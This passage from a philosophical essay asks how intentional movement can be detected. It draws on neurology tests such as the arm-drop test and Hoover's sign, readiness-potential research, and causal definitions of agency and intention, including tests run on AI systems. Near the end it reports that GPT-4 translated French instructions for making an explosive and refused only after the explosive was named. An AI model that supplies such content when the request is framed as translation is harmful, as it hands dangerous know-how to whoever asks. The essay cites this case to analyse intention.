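Detecting that a movement is intentional is different from detecting which intention is behind it. Everyone in the clips of bottles and cups was reaching on purpose. An observer who could always tell drinking from pouring might still be unable to tell an arm that someone raises from one that a spasm lifts. Conversely, you can be sure that a man on a distant hill is waving his arms on purpose and have no idea why he is doing it.

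In 1980 the psychologists Shultz, Wells and Sarda studied whether young children can tell intended actions from mistakes, reflexes and passive movements. For example, a tap below the knee made a leg kick, or an experimenter moved a child's arm, and the children had to say whether the person whose limb moved had meant to move it. Three-year-olds could recognize mistakes as unintended, but children generally did not recognize reflexes and passive movements as unintended until about five.

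Other psychologists, including Astington and Perner, later questioned whether children who pass such tests understand intention. A child might only be considering whether people got what they wanted, and even children under three notice when they have failed at something. More importantly here, the children could see or feel the tap on the knee and the experimenter's hand on the arm, so they knew what had caused the movement without having to recognize a reflex from the way a leg moved.

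Adults usually rely on such causes too. If you see a patient's arm fall when a nurse takes her hand away, you will conclude that he did not lower it. You would conclude the same if the arm fell in a slightly unusual way, because you are relying on the nurse's hand and on what you know about injections.

Anscombe's observer may also succeed because she seldom has to make the distinction. Suppose 1,000 arms go up at a bus stop, 999 raised by their owners and one lifted by a spasm. Someone who says "He raised it" every time will be right 99.9% of the time, even if she can't tell a raising from a spasm. To find out whether she can, we would have to show her many arms of both kinds and count her mistakes about each. The Heider and Simmel film suggests that she would more often see a purpose where there was none than overlook one, although in a hospital ward her expectations might make the opposite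 mistake more common.

An intentional movement and an unintentional one can look the same and happen in the same surroundings. For example, two patients might lie in neighboring beds, each with one arm held up by a nurse. The doctor says "Let it drop", both nurses take their hands away, and both arms fall. One patient's injection has worn off, so he could have held his arm up, but he let it fall because the doctor asked him to. The other patient's arm is still paralyzed and would have fallen whatever he wanted. A visitor who saw and heard everything in the room could not tell which patient had acted. Duff rightly says that to recognize an intention we often need to know what the person would have done if things had been different, and the visitor cannot learn this by watching the arms fall. The doctor could find out by asking each patient to keep his arm up the next time the nurse lets go.

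## Telling an intentional movement by testing it

A doctor who asks the two patients to keep their arms up next time is doing an experiment. She changes only the request and sees whether the arms move differently. If one arm stays up and the other drops again, she has learned what each man can do now, which a film of the first falls could not have shown her.

To conclude anything about the first falls, she has to assume that nothing important changed in between, such as the last effects of an injection wearing off. Even then, she has better evidence that the person can control the limb than that he did so on a particular occasion, since he may have been dozing when the nurse let go. The same is true of the man in *Zettel* who offers to make any movement he is ordered to make.

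### An arm released above the face

If a patient lying on her back does not respond to requests, a doctor can hold her arm above her face and let go. According to *The Neurological Exam of a Comatose Patient*, an arm that is weak because of physical damage hits the face, whereas a patient whose weakness has no such cause makes a movement that keeps the arm from hitting it. *Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder*, a guide for doctors who treat patients before, during and after surgery, calls the result positive when patients avoid hitting themselves.

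The doctor releases the patient's hand from a position where gravity alone would bring it down on the face. If the hand lands somewhere else and nobody has touched it, the patient's muscles have probably pulled it aside. The doctor learns more this way than by watching the arm fall onto a mattress, where a limp arm and a deliberately relaxed one land in the same place.

*Post-operative functional neurological symptom disorder after anesthesia* describes a 21-year-old woman who followed no commands after a sinus operation. Her muscles twitched strongly when doctors stimulated a nerve, so the drugs were no longer paralyzing her. She did not react to cold water in her ears, but she moved when someone put a cold hand on her back, and her arm missed her face when doctors let it fall. After 90 minutes her family came in, and she began to open her eyes and interact with them. She said she had been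 aware since the doctors took out her breathing tube and remembered everything.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a doctor can learn from the test. Suppose that of 200 unresponsive patients, 100 are pretending and 100 are truly limp. A pretending patient's arm misses the face 70% of the time, and a limp arm does so 5% of the time, perhaps because of a stiff shoulder or a careless release.

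| | Pretending | Limp | Chance that the patient is pretending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm avoids the face | 70 | 5 | 70/75, or about 93% |
| Arm hits the face | 30 | 95 | 30/125, or 24% |

Before the test, the chance that the patient was pretending was 50%. It rises to about 93% if her arm misses her, but falls only to 24% if it hits her, because a patient who wants to seem limp can relax her arm and let it hit her. She would then be dropping her arm on purpose, and the test would not detect it.

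The chance that a patient is pretending, given her test result, also depends on how common pretense is. If only 10 of the 200 patients were pretending, we would expect 7 of them and 9.5 of the others to avoid the face, so avoidance would raise the chance of pretense only to about 42%. Repeating the test may not help much. If the two drops were independent, two hits in a row would lower the chance of pretense from the original 50% to about 9%, but someone determined to let her hand hit her face once will probably do so again.

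### Hoover's sign and tremor

Neurologists call a limb functionally weak if it is weak although they find no damage or electrical fault to explain it. The best-known test for this in a leg comes from Charles Franklin Hoover, who described it in 1908. A healthy person who lies on her back and lifts one leg automatically presses the other heel into the bed. Dolbow, El-Azzouni and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to assessing functional motor weakness*, set out the full procedure:

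1. The examiner puts a hand under each heel and asks the patient to press down with each leg as hard as she can.
2. The patient lifts her good leg. If the weak leg now presses down harder than it did when she was asked to press, the sign is present.
3. The patient tries to lift her weak leg. If the good heel presses down little or not at all, the sign is also present.

In the second step, the patient is thinking about her good leg, and the weak one turns out to be stronger than it seemed. She doesn't press that leg's heel down on purpose, since most people don't know that they do this. Hoover's sign therefore uses an unintentional movement to show that the leg works.

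Other tests work the same way. In one, the patient spreads the fingers of her good hand against resistance for two minutes while the examiner checks whether the fingers of the paralyzed hand spread too. To test for the abductor sign, the examiner compares how hard each leg pushes outward while the patient concentrates on the other leg. Each test's sensitivity is the share of functionally weak patients who show the sign, and its specificity is the share of other people tested who do not.

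| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover's sign, pooled | 94% | 99% | Several studies |
| Hoover's sign, tested prospectively | 63% | 100% | One study, with 8 functionally weak patients |
| Abductor sign | 100% | 100% | One study of 33 patients, whose examiners knew the diagnoses |
| Finger spreading | 100% | 100% | One study of 57 people, 10 of them functionally weak |

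The percentages for finger spreading compare functional weakness with physical weakness. All 36 healthy volunteers in the study also spread the fingers of the resting hand, as people with working nerves should.

The perfect scores come from small groups, and the 63% is five of eight patients, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%. *Quantitative Measurement of Hoover's Sign* (2026) also points out that doctors often use the sign to make the diagnosis, so a study that then checks the sign against the diagnosis is partly checking it against itself.

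In the Spinal Injuries Center test, the patient cannot bend her knee when asked, but it stays bent if the examiner bends it for her. This is the reverse of the deliberate drop, since the leg stays still but would fall if her muscles were not holding it.

Even without such a trick, the way a limb falls can help distinguish two causes of weakness if they affect the muscles differently. In *Validity of the “Drift without pronation” sign in conversion disorder*, patients held out their arms with palms up and eyes closed for ten seconds. The examiners looked for arms that sank without the palm turning inward, which they took as a sign of functional weakness.

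Suppose a patient has a tremor that shakes her right hand six times a second, and the examiner asks her to tap with her left hand three times a second. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease will usually continue at its own rate. A functional tremor often stops or takes on the rhythm of the tapping. Neurologists call this matching of rhythm entrainment, and they look for it in functional jerks too. *Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Neurophysiology in Jerky Movement Disorders* combines seven groups of patients with functional jerks, 170 people in all. About 75% showed features that did not fit other kinds of jerk, such as entrainment, a change when the patient was distracted, or an inconsistent order of muscle activity.

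### Brain activity before a movement

If an intentional movement began with a distinctive event in the brain, a doctor could look for that event directly. The best-known candidate is the readiness potential, also called the Bereitschaftspotential, a slow electrical change over the scalp that often precedes self-initiated movements by a second or more. It is too small to see before a single movement, so researchers record many movements, line up the recordings at the moment the muscle becomes active, and average the activity leading up to it. Averaging 100 movements reduces unrelated activity to about a tenth of its original size. Researchers can therefore use this method to study a type of movement in one person, but not to determine whether that person made a particular movement on purpose.

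Terada and colleagues (1995), in *Presence of Bereitschaftspotential preceding psychogenic myoclonus*, used this method with six patients whose sudden jerks doctors had diagnosed as functional. In five of them, a slow change like the readiness potential began 0.7 to 2.1 seconds before the jerk. The sixth patient had none before the jerks but a small one before voluntarily imitating them. Terada and colleagues concluded that finding the potential helps with the diagnosis, but that its absence does not show that a movement is involuntary.

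Later results support the second conclusion more clearly than the first. *Electrophysiology in Functional Movement Disorders* (2023) describes a study in which the potential preceded jerks in 86% of 29 patients with functional jerks and in none of five patients whose jerks had a physical cause. *Improving neurophysiological biomarkers for functional myoclonic movements* (2018) reports it in only 14 of 29 patients with functional jerks, and in none of those whose jerks came from abnormal activity in the cortex.

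The 29 patients in the first study also extended a wrist on purpose, and only 41% of them had the potential beforehand. If the potential were a mark of intention, they would have intended their jerks more often than the wrist movements they had agreed to make.

Tics are a harder case, because many people with Tourette syndrome feel an urge to make them and can hold them back for a while. In 1981 Obeso and colleagues reported that simple tics had no such potential before them, although it appeared when the same patients imitated their tics. Karp, Porter and colleagues (1996) repeated the comparison with five patients and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Simple motor tics may be preceded by a premotor potential*. *Elevated representational similarity of voluntary action and inhibition in Tourette syndrome* (2023) reports that some researchers call tics "unvoluntary", meaning that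 they are somewhat voluntary responses to an involuntary urge. Scratching an itch is a similar response.

Researchers also disagree about what the potential is. *Probing for intentions* (2025) describes the traditional view that it begins when the brain starts to prepare a movement or makes an unconscious decision to move. On a newer view, much of the slow rise comes from random fluctuations. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, develops a model of this kind. In its simplest form, a level of activity *x* changes over each short time Δt by

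Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise.

Here *I* is a weak, steady push toward moving, which might come from the experimenter's request to move at some point. The term *kx* makes *x* leak away as it rises. The person moves when *x* happens to cross a threshold. Because *x* must have been rising just before each crossing, averaging backward from the crossings shows a gradual rise even if the person made no decision when the rise began. Schurger also built into the model the slow fluctuation of brain activity, which means that a high level tends to stay high for a while.

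Random fluctuations may not fully explain the readiness potential. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) had 36 people press a button at their own pace and varied how predictable the result was. They concluded that the potential reflects what people expect their movement to bring about, which is close to James's view that an idea of a movement's effects comes before the movement.

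Whichever view is right, we cannot answer the subtraction question with the readiness potential. According to *Differentiating tics from functional (psychogenic) movements with electrophysiological tools*, nobody has shown that it precedes externally triggered voluntary movements. A woman who raises her arm because she sees a bus might therefore have no readiness potential, and a patient might have one before a jerk that feels involuntary to her.

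### Patients who are not pretending

Hoover's sign appears both in patients who experience their weakness as involuntary and in people who are faking, so it does not show that a patient is faking. Dolbow and colleagues report that only a small minority of people with functional disorders deliberately fake their symptoms. *Positive Clinical Signs in Functional Neurological Disorders* (2025) says that such signs reveal a preserved capacity for voluntary movement, but a person can have a capacity and be unable to use it when she wants to, as when she cannot remember a friend's name until an hour later.

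Suppose now that, in the invented example of the falling arm, 100 of the 200 patients have a limp arm, 80 have a functional disorder and only 20 are pretending, and that the last two groups avoid the face equally often. We would then expect 75 arms to avoid the face, of which 5 would be limp, 56 would belong to patients with a functional disorder and 14 to patients who are pretending. An arm that avoids the face is still about 93% likely not to be limp, but only about 19% likely to belong to someone who is pretending.

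Anscombe's question "Why?" separates the cases differently.

| | Physical weakness | Functional weakness | Pretended weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the leg press down harder than it does when asked? | No | Often | Often |
| Does the person experience the weakness as involuntary? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could she honestly give her reason for keeping the leg still? | No | No | Yes |

Hoover's sign separates only the first column from the other two, so a doctor who wants to know whether a patient is keeping her leg still on purpose needs something like Anscombe's question. That question separates the last column from the other two if people answer it honestly, but people who are pretending have a motive not to.

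A functional jerk is harder to classify. The patient says that it just happens, so on Anscombe's account it is not intentional and resembles the jerk people make when falling asleep. Yet it may disappear when she is distracted, and a readiness potential, the brain activity seen before voluntary movements, may precede it. Davidson's theory allows that she could be jerking on purpose without knowing it, since he thought people could be wrong about their reasons, but we would need evidence of what she wanted and how the jerk was supposed to get it. Neither a readiness potential nor a change with distraction is evidence of that. People also breathe differently when they pay attention to their breathing, and it doesn't follow that they were breathing on purpose before. Without such evidence, it is better to accept the patient's answer.

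Functional weakness is harder to reconcile with the claim that people know at least what they are trying to do. The patient says that she is trying to lift her weak leg, but her good heel does not press down as it would if she were trying in the ordinary way. She may be trying, with something interrupting the process before it reaches either leg, or she may sincerely but wrongly believe that she is trying. Unlike the case of Landry's patient, Hoover's sign gives us a reason to take the second explanation seriously, though it does not show which is correct.

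### Patterns in a life

Some philosophers think it was a mistake to look for intentions in the brain. In *Studying Brains. What could neurometaphysics be to NeurotechEU?*, Bransen and Oude Maatman (2023) read Wittgenstein's subtraction question much as Schroeder does, as a challenge to the search for a decision-like event behind each movement.

Kalis (2019) gives a fuller argument in *No Intentions in the Brain*, starting from a review by Uithol and colleagues of research on the lateral prefrontal cortex, which scientists associate with the control of action. If an intention to eat an apple were a single brain state, it should stay much the same from the decision until the eating, whichever apple the person picks up. But Uithol and colleagues found that activity in this area keeps changing and varies with what the person perceives. They concluded that the concept of intention is of little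 use to the science of action control, while Kalis concludes that intentions were never brain states.

On Kalis's account, to say that Charles intends to go to a party next week is to say that a certain pattern exists, spread over time and place. He prepares for the party, looks forward to it, makes no other plans for that evening, and gives the right sort of answer if someone asks whether he has bought a present. No single part of the pattern is essential. If he keeps saying he will go but makes no preparations and keeps forgetting about it, there may be no fact of the matter about whether he intends to. Kalis compares having an intention to having a quick temper rather than to having a car. Since an intention is not a thing or a state, it doesn't cause anything, and Charles gets himself to the party.

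Kalis is probably right that no brain scan taken at one moment could show that Charles intends to go to a party, partly because a scan would not contain the invitation. Her account also allows for mistakes, because Charles can say he intends to go when the rest of the pattern is missing.

The argument from changing brain activity is weaker. A wave crossing a lake is made of different water from moment to moment, but it is still one wave and can tip over a boat. An intention might likewise consist of brain activity that keeps changing. Following Richard Scheer, Kalis also claims that we don't say someone intended to go to a party from five until eight and then revised his intention. But it is natural to say that Charles intended to go until his daughter fell ill.

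Kalis's account fits raising an arm less well than going to a party. Following Wittgenstein, she says that nobody can have an intention for only a moment, whatever comes before and after. But a woman who sees a glass sliding off a table and puts out her hand to catch it acts on purpose, though she didn't have that intention a second earlier and won't have it a second later. Kalis could reply that the surroundings include the glass, the table and the woman's habit of saving things from breaking. But those surroundings would be the same if a spasm had moved her hand, as they were for the gymnastics pupil.

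### Changing what a movement leads to

Part of Charles's pattern is what he would do if things were different. If his friends moved the party to Friday, he would go on Friday. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea precise. The paper aims to identify agents in machine-learning systems, but its definition also applies to people and animals. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently.

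A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a company that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it chose to go only with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left the rest of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

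pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30, so it should go right. Now suppose that the experimenter changes one thing.

| What the experimenter does | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | If it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Usually puts the cheese on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
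| Makes the ice usually reverse the mouse's choice (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

If the mouse changes direction in both cases, its movement depends on where that movement leads. The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If she makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse will no longer care which way the ice sends it, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

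The mouse has to be aware of the change, for example from repeated trials. Otherwise it will keep going right, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it is like the rock. Likewise, a woman will keep raising her arm at a bus stop that closed yesterday if nobody has told her.

A thermostat is a borderline case. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say much the same about a machine-learning system whose behavior no longer changes after training, taken together with its training process. A blink resembles the thermostat. It protects the eye,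 and evolution might have produced a different reflex if blinking had harmed eyes, but a person's blink would not change if she learned that this time it would do harm.

The arm-drop test is a simple version of this method. The doctor can release the patient's arm above her face and then beside it. A limp arm falls the same way both times, but an aware patient may move hers aside only when it would hit her. If she does, that is good evidence that the arm's path depends on what would happen if it fell straight. It is not enough to show that she intended the movement, since people also throw up an arm against a flying ball before they have time to think.

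The definition also identifies which systems are agents, but not which of their movements are actions. The gymnastics pupil is still an agent when a spasm lifts her arm.

### Which outcomes the agent intended

Even when we know that someone acted, we may not know what she was trying to bring about. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, combines Anscombe's ideas with the mathematics of causes to address this problem. Practicing a sport makes people fit, helps them live longer and wins some of them medals, so we can't tell from the practice alone which of these effects an athlete wants. Compagno suggests interfering with one effect. If we bar some athletes from competitions and they practice as much as before, they were probably not doing it for the medals.

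In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) test intention by asking what would happen if the outcome were guaranteed, rather than prevented. They say that a person intends to cause an outcome by an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some alternative action would make the alternative just as good for her. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

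To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob, the trouble and risk of starting a fire are worth −3, and he doesn't care about the car.

| What Bob does | Value to Bob |
|---|---|
| Starts the fire | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Does nothing | 0 |
| Does nothing, but gets the insurance money anyway | 10 |
| Does nothing, but Alice's car is destroyed anyway | 0 |

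If Bob were guaranteed the money anyway, doing nothing would be at least as good as starting the fire, so he intended to get the money. Starting the fire would still be better if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. This agrees with Anscombe's view of the man at the pump who knows the water is poisoned but is only doing his job.

People often have several reasons for an action. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and she would keep her money if she could get only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if all of them were guaranteed, would make the alternative as good as the action. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but it does not belong to that set.

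This refinement does not fully meet Davidson's challenge. Suppose Larry values a haircut at 5, a cream soda at 5, and the trip to Gus at −3, so going is worth 7. If he were guaranteed only one of the two, staying at home would be worth 5, and he would still go. He would stay only if both were guaranteed, so the definition implies that he went for both. It rules out the possibility that he wanted both but went only for the haircut, because it assumes that everything he values counts toward his choice.

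The definition also makes a more basic assumption, that there was a choice. It starts with something the agent does and asks which of its outcomes she intended. Suppose we apply it to the paralyzed patient, who was tired of having his arm in the air, and treat the arm's fall as his action. Getting the same relief with his arm still up would have been just as good for him, so by the definition he intended to get relief by letting his arm fall, even though he did not let it fall. Ward and colleagues can reply that they were defining the intention *with which* someone acts, which they distinguish from intentional action. Compagno likewise says that we have to assume that practicing a sport is an action before we can learn what it is for by interfering with its effects.

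Ward and colleagues' second definition relies only on behavior. An agent intends an outcome if it would act differently once that outcome was guaranteed. This gives the right result for the paralyzed patient, because his arm would have fallen whether or not he could get relief some other way. But it gives the wrong result for Davidson's climber. If he had known that a second rope was about to take the other man's weight, the thought of letting go would not have tempted and unnerved him, and his hand would have stayed closed. The definition therefore counts him as intending to be rid of the weight when he loosened his grip, although he did not loosen it on purpose.

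The two definitions agree only for an agent that would respond in the best way to every change. The climber doesn't meet this condition, because his nerves would still have made his hand go slack if squeezing the rope harder would have released the other man. Testing many changes can therefore show that a movement is unintentional even if it looked intentional after one change. Sensitivity improved the causal theory in the same way, but the nurse who moves a patient's limp arm as the patient wishes is still a counterexample.

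Ward and colleagues tested the behavioral definition on artificial systems. Researchers had trained one system to play a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin right in front of the system, it went on to the end anyway, so it did not intend to get the coin. A system trained with coins in many places did change its route.

Another of their examples shows how an intervention can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, and named the explosive, the model refused. A mechanical reading of the definition implies that the model had intended to teach him, since it stopped once he had the knowledge. But naming the explosive may have changed how the model interpreted the text, or made avoiding harm more important to it than being helpful. Doctors face the same difficulty,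 because hearing that her hand is about to fall on her face may change what a patient wants to do.

All these tests also have to be done on another occasion, because the two patients' arms have already fallen. If the doctor shouted "Stop!" just as an arm began to fall, she would come closer to testing the movement itself. But a limp arm falls in only about 0.4 seconds, not much longer than a person needs to hear a shout and respond, so a man who let his arm fall on purpose might not catch it in time. If he did catch it, the doctor would know that he had control of his arm, but she would still have to infer that the fall would have been intentional if she had kept quiet.
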